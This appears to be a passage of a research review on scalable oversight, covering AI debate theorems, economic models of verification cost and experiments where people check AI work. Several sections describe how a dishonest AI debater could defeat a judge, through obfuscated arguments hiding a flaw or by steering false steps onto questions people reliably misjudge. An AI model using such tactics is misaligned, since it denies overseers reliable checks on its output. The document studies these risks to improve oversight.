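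Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of about 10³⁰ numbers, which is too many for the judge to check. Alice must also state how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits that half, and after 100 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which a computer can test quickly. If her total was right, she can give the right count at every split, and Bob can't find a wrong half to pick.

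The judge can learn about an enormous tree from a single branch only because a capable opponent chose that branch. If Alice's total was off by one and Bob picked halves at random, they would almost certainly finish at a number Alice had described correctly, and the judge would accept the wrong total.

The theorem therefore assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy. They say that practical debate depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which needs testing in each setting. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should instead study what debaters can learn, because no machine, however superhuman, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. This is a fair criticism of the 2018 theorem's scope, but it doesn't count against debate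 on tasks easier than the worst case.

### An argument with 1,000 steps

Suppose an AI system gives an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the conclusion depends on every step. An evaluator who checks *k* steps at random finds the false one with probability *k*/1,000. Checking 10 steps finds it 1% of the time, and finding it 90% of the time takes 900 checks.

An opponent who knows where the false step is can say which half of the argument contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. For an argument of about 1,000 steps, this takes about 10 rounds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the evaluator judges only the one step that remains. An argument with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The work grows with the logarithm of the argument's length, so arguments could become vastly longer without adding much work for the evaluator.

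If the whole argument is written down, the opponent can name the step they dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge must then read. For a computation with *s* elementary operations, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. The judge reads log₂ *s* bits to identify the disputed operation and three more for its claimed result and two inputs. For 1,000 operations, that is about 13 bits. They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, so the total can't be reduced by much.

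These numbers are very small, but they count bits, not the hours a judge spends. An expert can read "step 613 is false" in a second and then need a week to find out whether that is true. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose Bob worked out the right answer some other way, so he knows that the 1,000-step argument has a false step, but not which one. In each round he has to guess which half contains it. The chance that ten guesses lead him to the false step is 1 in 1,024, about the same as finding it by checking one step at random. The evaluator again needs roughly 900 checks for a miss rate of 10%.

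Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano drew attention to this in 2020 and called it the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument has many steps and at least one flaw that neither debater can locate. In one of their examples, Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the intervals contains a factor. But Bob, the other debater, would have to factor the number to say which one, and that is practically impossible.

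A trick from logic produces arguments of this sort for any false claim *S*. Alice picks a statement *B* that neither debater can settle, and offers two subclaims:

- *B* implies *S*;
- if "*B* implies *S*" is true, then *S* is true.

Together, *B* and "*B* implies *S*" establish *S*, as the judge can easily confirm. If *S* is false, exactly one of the two is false, and which one depends on *B*, because logicians count "*B* implies *S*" as true whenever *B* is false. After ten rounds of splitting every subclaim this way, each with a new unsettled statement, Alice has 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. Real arguments are seldom this contrived, but when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, the debaters built arguments for wrong answers in which the flaw was just as hard to find.

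The evaluator can't simply believe Bob when he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long argument and get sound ones rejected. But if the evaluator never believes him, it will accept flawed arguments. The only reliable remedy in this example is to check most of the steps, and an evaluator that can do that hardly needs a debate.

### Doubly-efficient debate

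The 2018 theorem put no limit on the debaters' computing. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. They called this doubly-efficient debate. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning in a form a person could check, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

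If the reasoning takes *T* steps, and each question to a person has length *l*, the theorem gives these costs:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing | *O*(*T* log *T*) |
| Judge's computing | *O*(*l* log *T*) |
| Questions put to people | *O*(1) |

The notation *O*(…) means "at most a constant times", so *O*(1) is a number that doesn't grow with *T*. The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

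For the 1,000-step argument, Bob predicts what a careful person would say about each step and reports the one that would fail. A person then judges that step, so a machine does nearly all of the checking. This relies on Bob predicting human judgement well. In training, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters use what they already know about human judgement, and people answer only the judge's questions. After training, no person is involved in the checking, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

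Alice can no longer obfuscate, because she must explain every hard subclaim. To claim that an interval contains no factors, she would have to write out an argument that a person could check line by line, and for a huge interval she can't. But the same rule excludes many honest answers. A model might solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes a million steps to spell out for a person, so both debaters would have to work through a billion steps. The 2023 paper leaves open what to do when no written argument of manageable length exists, which may be the case when a model relies on tacit knowledge.

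People also disagree with each other, so a realistic oracle gives its answers with probabilities. For this case the theorem needs a stability condition. Write *M* for the procedure that Alice follows and *O* for the oracle. *M* is *K*-Lipschitz if, for every other oracle *O*′, the difference

|P(*M* answers yes using *O*) − P(*M* answers yes using *O*′)|

is less than *K* times the largest difference between the two oracles on any single question. A small *K* means that slightly different raters would lead to almost the same conclusion. The number of questions for people is then *O*(*K*²), and the honest debater's computing is *O*(*K*²*T* log *T*).

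Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

A constant number of human judgements can still be very large. In the published protocol, the judge settles a disputed step by taking 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. Even for *K* = 1, this is about 20 million human judgements. Proofs of this kind rarely use tight constants, and the team's computer-checked version of the theorem has different ones. The theorem shows that the number of judgements stops growing with length, but leaves open whether that number is practical.

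The stability condition also excludes one of the paper's motivating cases, a contract in which a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses that must all pass, and raters almost always approve a sound clause. If they become 0.01 percentage points less likely to approve each one, the chance that the whole contract passes falls by more than 9 points. *K* is therefore close to 1,000, and *K*² is about a million, far more than the 1,000 judgements needed for a person to read every clause. The protocol only saves human judgements if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps.

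### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything out takes a lot of work, so theorists went back to splitting claims into subclaims and looked for a way to ensure that obfuscation would not be rewarded. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They split that subclaim and repeat the process until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob was, but she loses if she got the direction wrong.

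A one-round version of the 1,000-step example shows why this helps. Bob doesn't know where the false step is, so he says that each step is 99.9% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. Alice has hidden the flaw from herself as well as from Bob, so she doesn't know either. If she picks a step and says that his number is too low, she gains 0.001 with probability 0.999 and loses 0.999 with probability 0.001, so on average she gains nothing. She also gets a reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the main claim, so she would have done better to give the right answer.

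This process ends without anyone finding the flaw. The protocol withholds the reward from arguments whose author can't show that the doubts are mistaken, which is a problem when the argument is sound. If all 1,000 steps are true and Alice knows it, she can pick any of them and gain 0.001, so she earns almost exactly what she did with the obfuscated argument. To avoid this, she needs an argument that depends less on each step, which the theorem defines as follows. A way of splitting a claim is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. *ρ* is 1,000 for a conclusion that needs all of 1,000 steps, and 4 for a majority vote among studies when two-thirds of them are in favour.

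The theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every subquestion correctly and can split the claim stably through *d* levels, she can expect to earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any Bob. And whatever Alice does, some Bob with moderately more computing can hold her average earnings to

P(Alice's answer is right) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is an error that shrinks as Bob gets more computing. Together, these imply that a well-trained Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, provided that stable arguments exist for them. When an honest argument isn't stable, the protocol rejects it, which means that it keeps the miss rate low by accepting false alarms. The July 2026 revision corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint, which had defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong.

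Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the extra computing as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on it can be very large. Bob's computing includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. Bob's computing also includes a factor of 1/*η*², and *η* has to be much smaller than 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) for the rewards to be meaningful. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, guaranteeing that Alice is right on 90% of questions makes this second factor about 42 billion. These are upper limits from a proof, and actual training might need far less computing.

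### What the 2026 bounds add

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems and proves that no other protocol can do much better without new assumptions. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob objects that the split is too sensitive, she loses. Otherwise they continue from a subclaim that Bob picks at random, using weights he calculates from the structure of the argument, so he never needs to know where the mistake is.

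Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and says 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support it, so she must have misdescribed at least 17 of her 66. Bob has a better than 25% chance of finding one of these with a single random pick, and nine picks catch her more than 90% of the time. Nine picks are still enough if there are 999 studies and she says 666 support the drug. But if she says only 50 of the 99 do, a single misdescribed study would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it with one pick falls to 2%, so the protocol lets him reject arguments that depend on so few studies being described correctly.

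Real arguments have layers, because each study rests on its own evidence. With sensitivity *ρ* at each of *d* levels, one run of the protocol catches a false claim with probability at least *ρ*^(−*d*). For five layers of 99 subclaims with *ρ* = 4, that probability is 1 in 1,024. About 2,400 runs, each ending in one human judgement, bring the miss rate down to 10%, while checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements. Each additional layer still multiplies the number of runs needed by four. If more capable systems produce deeper arguments, and not just wider ones, the number of human judgements needed to check them this way grows exponentially with depth.

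The lower bound covers any method that treats human judgement as a black box. Let *k* be the number of times that Bob and the judge together consult human judgement, counting Bob's predictions of what people would say. If *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the result of Li and colleagues implies that, for the hardest flaw to find,

*m* + *f* ≥ 1 − *k*/*ρ*^*d*.

An evaluator who checks nothing cannot get the sum of the two error rates, *m* + *f*, below 1, and each consultation lowers the sum by at most 1/*ρ*^*d*. For the 1,000-step argument, *ρ*^*d* is 1,000, so the sum is still at least 0.99 after ten consultations, and getting both error rates down to 10% takes at least 800. Doubly-efficient debate is also subject to this bound. The human checks only one step because Bob goes through the rest.

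The table gives the number of steps that someone has to check for a miss rate of 10% with no false alarms.

| Steps in the argument | One false step, nobody knows where | One false step, opponent knows where | At least a quarter of the steps false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1, after 10 rounds | 9 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1, after 14 rounds | 9 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 1, after 17 rounds | 9 |

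Chen, Kalai and Xi reach a similar limit with a single prover. They distrust debate because it needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They found single-prover protocols for robust computations, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change. The verifier then needs on the order of 1/*ε* spot checks, however long the computation is. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would help with random slips. But if *r* people judge each of the 1,000 steps, changing about *r*/2 of the 1,000*r* answers, or 0.05% of them however large *r* is, is still enough to overturn the conclusion. To be robust in this sense, the argument itself needs independent lines of support.

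### What the theorems leave to experiment

The theorems show that a weak judge can check very long arguments with little computation if the arguments are robust or if an opponent can find the flaws. They don't show how much of what AI systems produce meets either condition. Conclusions drawn from many studies or pieces of evidence may well be robust. Programs and mathematical proofs often aren't, because a single wrong line can ruin them, so the evaluator depends on an opponent or a program that can go through every line. Researchers could estimate how often opponents succeed by planting one flaw in each of a set of long outputs of different lengths and recording how often a model as capable as the one that wrote them finds it. If the success rate fell in proportion to length, obfuscation would be a problem in practice as well as in theory.

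All of these protocols also end with a person answering a small question, and most of the theorems assume that the answer is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim even when the person does it properly, and how often the person does it wrongly. Each application has to supply both rates. The 2023 theorem on doubly-efficient debate allows for raters who disagree at random, but the paper lists systematic errors as an open problem, and the researchers warn in their slides on the work that debaters may exploit questions that people reliably get wrong.

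An average error rate would hide this. Suppose that people misjudge only 1% of small questions. In a 1,000-step argument, that is about ten steps, and a dishonest debater who can predict which ten will put the false step among them. The miss rate for that argument could then approach 100%, even if an opponent pointed out the flaw. Experiments therefore need to measure how well people judge the questions a capable adversary would choose, rather than a random sample of easy ones.

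## Economic models of the effort spent on checking

The theorems about debate measure the effort of checking by the number of questions a judge has to ask. In practice, an evaluator pays for expert hours and can also decide not to check. Several papers from 2026 model these costs and choices. Their conclusions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what makes checking expensive.

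### Feedback delay and scarce experience

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* numbers tasks from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate, and gives each task *i* two costs:

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

*K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI systems. In the second formula, *w* is an expert's wage, *S* is the expert's stock of experience, and *t* is the feedback delay, the time it takes to find out whether an output was good. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. The delay adds to the cost even if reading the output takes only an hour, because someone remains responsible for it in the meantime. Experience reduces the cost because experts can often foresee how an output will turn out.

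The cost to automate falls as *K* grows, but *K* doesn't appear in the formula for the cost to verify, so the conclusion that automation gets ahead of verification follows almost directly from the choice of formulas. The formula for the cost to verify also has no term for the length of the output or the capability of the policy, so it can't be used on its own to show that verification cost rises with the capability gap.

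The model connects the two through experience. It assumes that people gain experience from routine work, that they lose it at a steady rate, and that AI takes over the routine work. It then derives a long-run level of experience:

*S* = (routine work + simulated practice) / rate of loss.

In the paper's illustration, routine work shrinks in proportion to the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people. If that share reached 50%, verification would eventually cost twice as much, and at 90% it would cost ten times as much, assuming fixed wages and no simulated practice. The paper cites a relative fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the assumption that routine work shrinks, but it doesn't show whether anyone has become worse at checking.

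Using a more experienced expert can also make verification more expensive. If hourly wages grow as experience to the power 1.5, an expert with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but charges eight times as much per hour, so the check costs twice as much. This would matter most where very few people are qualified, as in specialised areas of mathematics.

In the model, a firm uses AI whenever it costs less than a person's wage, and verifies the result only if verification fits within a budget. When verification is too expensive, the firm still deploys AI, but without verifying the result. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm.

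Suppose automating a job saves a firm $5,000 and verifying the output costs $8,000. The output has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that does $200,000 of damage, of which the firm would pay $20,000. Deploying without verification leaves the firm $4,000 better off after $1,000 in expected damages, while verifying first leaves it at least $3,000 worse off. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, its expected loss from an unverified output would be $10,000, and it would do better to keep doing the job by hand. The prediction therefore depends on who pays for failures, which is why the paper favours strict liability and compulsory insurance.

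### Effort in proportion to the size of the task

A model with no term for length can't settle whether bigger jobs need disproportionately more checking. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, starts from the size of the task. A task consists of *E* decisions, and the human effort it takes is

*H* = (*ν* + *r* + *c* + *s*) × *E*.

The novelty *ν* is the share of decisions that the AI can't predict from what it already knows, so a person has to say what they want. The other terms are the effort per decision spent reviewing the output (*r*), correcting it (*c*) and splitting up the work (*s*). If *ν* is 0.3 and the other terms add up to 0.1, a task with 1,000 decisions takes 400 units of effort and one with 2,000 takes 800.

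Liang says that the linear growth is an assumption and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". Under this assumption, better AI reduces the effort per decision, but doubling the task's size still doubles the effort unless all four terms fall to zero. In Liang's simulations, effort grew in proportion to task size in all four settings. At the same level of novelty, a more capable model that could correct itself required 57% less effort. But the simulations don't test Liang's assumptions, because they are built on them.

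Liang then adds verifiability, *v*, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how far a program can check the output. The AI uses those checks to correct itself at rate *α*.

| | A program can check the output | A person has to check the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine work** | Simple bug fixes: effort stays roughly constant | Standard reports: *r* × *E* |
| **Novel work** | A new algorithm with tests: *ν*(1 − *αv*) × *E* | Frontier research: (*ν* + *r*) × *E* |

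Automatic checking doesn't remove the linear growth for novel work, because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the person wanted. In one illustration, Liang sets the effort per decision to

*ν*(1 − 0.8*v*) + 0.05(1 − *v*) + 0.02.

With *ν* at 0.3, this is 0.37 when no automatic checking is possible and 0.08 when a program can check everything. Effort falls by almost four-fifths, but a task ten times as large still takes ten times the effort. Novel decisions account for 0.06 of the remaining 0.08 and coordination for 0.02, leaving no human review. The model therefore allows work in a checkable format to be verified with little effort, as long as someone still says what the work should do. Liang also chose the 0.8, and if it were 1, the novelty term would disappear when a program could check everything.

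The growth would be slower than linear if the AI learned during the task. If the chance that a decision is novel falls as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of decisions so far, a person has to settle about 7 of the first 1,000 decisions and about 10 of the first 10,000. Liang considers this the most likely way for the framework to fail.

The formula describes a fixed AI system doing larger tasks, whereas the capability gap widens as the systems change. In another of Liang's calculations, each step of a task succeeds with a fixed probability, and a person checks often enough to keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more. They have to check every 22 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and every 223 steps if it is 99.9% reliable. A 1,000-step task with the first system therefore needs about 45 checks, as does a 10,000-step task with the second. Human effort can stay level if reliability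 improves as fast as tasks grow, provided that a check takes the same time however many steps it covers.

### Longer outputs

That proviso fails if an evaluator has to read every step, and the cost grows faster still if they have to compare distant parts of an output. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, allow for this with the formula

checking cost = *τ*₀ × length^*β*, with *β* ≥ 1,

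where *τ*₀ is a base cost. They offer it as a stylised example and don't derive *β* from anything else in their model. Its value makes a large difference. The table shows what happens when an output that takes 2 hours to check becomes ten times as long.

| *β* | Increase in checking cost | New checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 20 hours |
| 1.5 | about 32 times | about 63 hours |
| 2 | 100 times | 200 hours |

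The exponent *β* also determines whether checking work still takes less time than doing it as the work gets longer. By Leike's figures, reviewing a conference paper takes 1.2% as long as writing it. If writing time grows in proportion to length, that share stays the same when *β* is 1. If *β* is 1.5, reviewing takes longer than writing once the work is about 7,000 times the length of a conference paper. If *β* is 2, this happens at 83 times the length.

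Requiring *β* to be at least 1 rules out the most favourable result from debate theory, in which the judge's work grows only with the logarithm of the length.

### Rarer flaws

A better policy may make fewer mistakes, and rare mistakes take more work to find. If a share *p* of outputs are flawed, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one flawed output is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed output, an evaluator has to check about 3/*p* randomly sampled outputs, where *p* is the fraction that are flawed. That is about 300 samples if 1% of outputs are flawed and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. At 2 hours per output, the work rises from 600 hours to 6,000. An evaluator who misses 20% of flaws would need about a quarter more samples. This is the time needed to find out how reliable a policy is. Judging a particular output doesn't take longer just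 because flaws are rare.

Rarer flaws also do less harm in total. Suppose a check costs $5 and always catches a flaw that would otherwise cost $1,000. When 1% of outputs are flawed, each check prevents $10 of damage on average and is worth doing. At 0.1% it prevents only $1, so it makes sense to stop checking and accept the loss. This reasoning fails if people give better AI systems more important work, because each flaw may then do much more damage.

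It can also fail if the number of outputs grows faster than accuracy improves, or if reviewers become less careful. Naito argues that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are flawed and reviewers detect 90% of the errors, catching 90 and missing 10. A better model then produces 30,000 outputs, of which 0.1% are flawed, but the reviewers are less careful and detect only half of the errors. They now catch 15 and miss 15, so their records would show a large improvement even though more flawed outputs were getting through.

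In research, evaluators may also need to catch a larger share of flawed results over time. Avestimehr and colleagues model a system that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that a verifier accepts, and trains on them. Suppose half the candidates are flawed, and the verifier misses 1% of the flawed ones and accepts every sound one. If 10% of candidates are new and correct, about 5% of the additions to the collection are flawed. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only 0.1% of candidates are new and correct, 83% of the additions are flawed. To bring that share back to 5%, the verifier could miss only about 0.01% of flawed candidates.

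Those percentages follow from the model's account of how candidates enter the collection, but the effort needed to reach such a low miss rate depends on another assumed exponent. A hundredfold reduction takes 100 times the effort if the miss rate falls in inverse proportion to effort, and 10,000 times if it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of effort. A more capable policy could ease the requirement by proposing more results that are both new and correct.

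### When workers stop checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to AI and who chooses how carefully to check the result. They assume that each extra bit of checking finds fewer errors than the last and costs at least as much. In their model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate all of it or none, and a small change in circumstances can cause a sudden switch between the two.

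In one illustration of the model, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65%. A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors, scoring 0.1 on the model's scale of checking skill, does everything by hand if each task takes 1.3 units of effort. If each task takes 1.5 units, this worker delegates everything and checks nothing, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. A worker with a checking skill of 1 also delegates everything when doing a task by hand takes 1.5 units, but checks enough to raise the success rate to 81%.

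The sudden change is in delegation, while checking effort among workers who already delegate declines gradually as the AI gets more reliable. The skilled worker in the example would stop checking once the AI was right about 94% of the time, but the employer, who loses more from each failure, would benefit from some checking until it was right about 99% of the time. Between those levels, the worker checks nothing and misses every flaw. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* builds unverified deployment into its rules for firms, whereas Huang and colleagues derive it from the worker's own costs and benefits.

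### Estimating the exponent

Whether verification cost outpaces the capability gap depends on how fast the cost grows, and these models assume the growth rate. Liang sets the exponent for task size to 1, and Avestimehr and colleagues allow any exponent of 1 or more. An exponent below 1 would support people who expect verification cost to stay low, but neither formula allows one unless its assumptions change.

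Researchers could estimate the exponent by planting flaws in outputs of different lengths and measuring how long evaluators need at each length to reach the same miss and false-alarm rates. The exponent is 1.5 if an output ten times as long takes about 32 times as long to check, and 0.5 if it takes about three times as long.

Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new policy, because its outputs may be harder to check even at the same length. Suppose a new policy's outputs are twice as long as its predecessor's and would take 50% more time to check at equal length. If checking time grows with length raised to the power of 1.5, each output takes about 4.2 times as long to check. Companies' review records could provide the hours spent checking, but not the number of flaws the reviewers missed.

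## Experiments in which people check difficult work

Any estimate of how fast verification cost grows depends on how well people check difficult work and how long they take. Researchers have run experiments on this for several years, mostly with models that are now outdated, so their findings about the value of AI help may not apply to current tools. The findings about people working alone should still hold, because people don't read or reason any faster than they did in 2022.

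### Expertise and time

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA (2023) from 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search wouldn't answer them. Other specialists in the same fields got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, only 9 points better than guessing among the four options, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

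The non-specialists had time to look things up, but they lacked the years of study needed to judge what they found. This fits the earlier argument that the years spent training an evaluator are part of the cost of verification. If a new policy produces work in a field where only a few dozen people are qualified to judge it, paying other people to spend more hours checking will add few reliable verdicts.

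GPQA probably makes checking look harder than it is, because people had to find the answers themselves. An evaluator can read the AI system's reasoning and may also have a critique of it. Someone who couldn't have solved a problem may still recognise a mistake when a critique identifies it.

### Missed flaws, with and without critiques

Saunders and colleagues asked people to check summaries that others had deliberately written to contain a hard-to-detect flaw. Some of the people checking had eight model-written critiques to choose from. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without critiques. The critiques didn't seem to make people much less discriminating. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the flaws reported without critiques to be valid, and 71% of those reported with them.

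Participants had no time limit and were told to spend long enough to cover every possible flaw at least 90% of the time, yet those working alone missed almost three-quarters of the planted flaws. Evaluators' sense of having checked thoroughly is therefore a poor guide to what share of the flaws they missed, and a company that lets reviewers decide when to stop may be getting much less checking than it thinks.

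With the critiques, people took slightly longer because they had more flaws to write down, but they missed a smaller share of them. Comparing the critiques with a second reader expresses this benefit in hours. If two people each find 27% of the flaws independently, together they find 47%. In practice, the second reader is more likely to miss a flaw that the first missed, so together they would find less than 47%. The critiques therefore helped at least roughly as much as a second reader would.

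Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to explain them. They had the model write several answers and picked the best one in two ways, first by the model's own score for whether each answer was flawed, then by how severe a flaw its critiques had identified, as judged by a person. Selecting by score yielded better answers than selecting by critique. An evaluator who gets only a score knows that something may be wrong but still has to find it, which often takes hours.

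Two years later, OpenAI tested AI critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and tried to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the programs. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, followed by their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

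Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to, wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, though more than those of contractors working alone. But they were no more complete than CriticGPT's. The contractors mostly removed false alarms, which may take much less than 50 minutes. They seldom found what the model had overlooked, so their miss rate depended heavily on the model's.

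McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second annotators who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Finding one seriously flawed answer thus took about 4 reviews with critiques and about 17 without. The real saving may be smaller, because reading a critique can lead people to see a problem that isn't there. The main experiment also used short programs, and McAleese and colleagues didn't study bugs spread over many parts of a program.

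More recent experiments show that people don't always act on the flaws they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments, so their miss rate (56%) and false-alarm rate (10%) add up to 0.66. Flagging at random would give 1. But the experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of those where the AI was right, so if the final rating is what counts, most of the work of detecting the errors was wasted.

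Critiques may also make reviewers less independent of each other. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish anything, but we would expect this pattern if the critique had anchored their opinions. If so, a conference that uses four reviewers to catch each other's mistakes would get less checking than four independent reviewers would provide.

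### Judging a debate

The theorems about debate assume skilled debaters and a judge who answers small questions correctly, so researchers have tested how well people do in practice. Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues created an artificial gap by letting debaters read a science-fiction story that was hidden from the judge. The judge chose between two answers to a question about the story, seeing only the arguments and short quotations that software had verified. The 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters, included 12 members of a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with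 4 for consultancies.

Judges could stop whenever they liked, but each extra round cost them points. If *p* is the probability a judge finally gave to the correct answer, and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue, the score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure they did worse consulting a single adviser than they would have done by answering 50% at once. The penalty of 0.05 per round is arbitrary, but few other experiments deduct anything for the judge's time.

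People arguing for the wrong answer in consultancies fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. With GPT-4 in both formats, judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Judges did better in debates and worse in consultancies with the human advisers, who were more skilled than GPT-4. That is encouraging for debate as the capability gap widens, but the differences between the GPT-4 and human results weren't statistically significant.

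A year later, AI debaters had become good enough to help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions and had each model generate many arguments, then had another model pick the most persuasive. Their 21 trained judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with neither. People who had read the whole story scored about 89% on questions of this kind.

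By a rough estimate, debate brought judges close to a reader's accuracy in about half a reader's time. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements in somewhat over a thousand hours, an average of a little more than nine minutes each across all formats. The stories were about 7,000 tokens long, perhaps 5,000 words, which takes around 20 minutes to read. Letting judges question the debaters didn't make the judges more accurate, so a written transcript would have been enough.

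However, the debaters could prove what the story said by quoting it. Khan and colleagues point out that without confirmed quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. The judges also began with almost no opinion about the answer, which is rare for disputed questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judged factual claims about it and were right 70% of the time with debate.

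In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, played both debaters. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and recruited 507 people online across five experiments. There was no hidden story and no tool for confirming quotations. About half the participants in each experiment started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

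Each person answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. The debaters had three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn, so a debate took a few minutes to read. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The table compares the share of wrong verdicts in three of the studies that included both debate and a single adviser.

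| | Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly experienced debaters | about 50%, by guessing | 26% | 16% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained annotators | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Carro and colleagues | People recruited online, one session each | 59%, before the debate | 51% | 42% |

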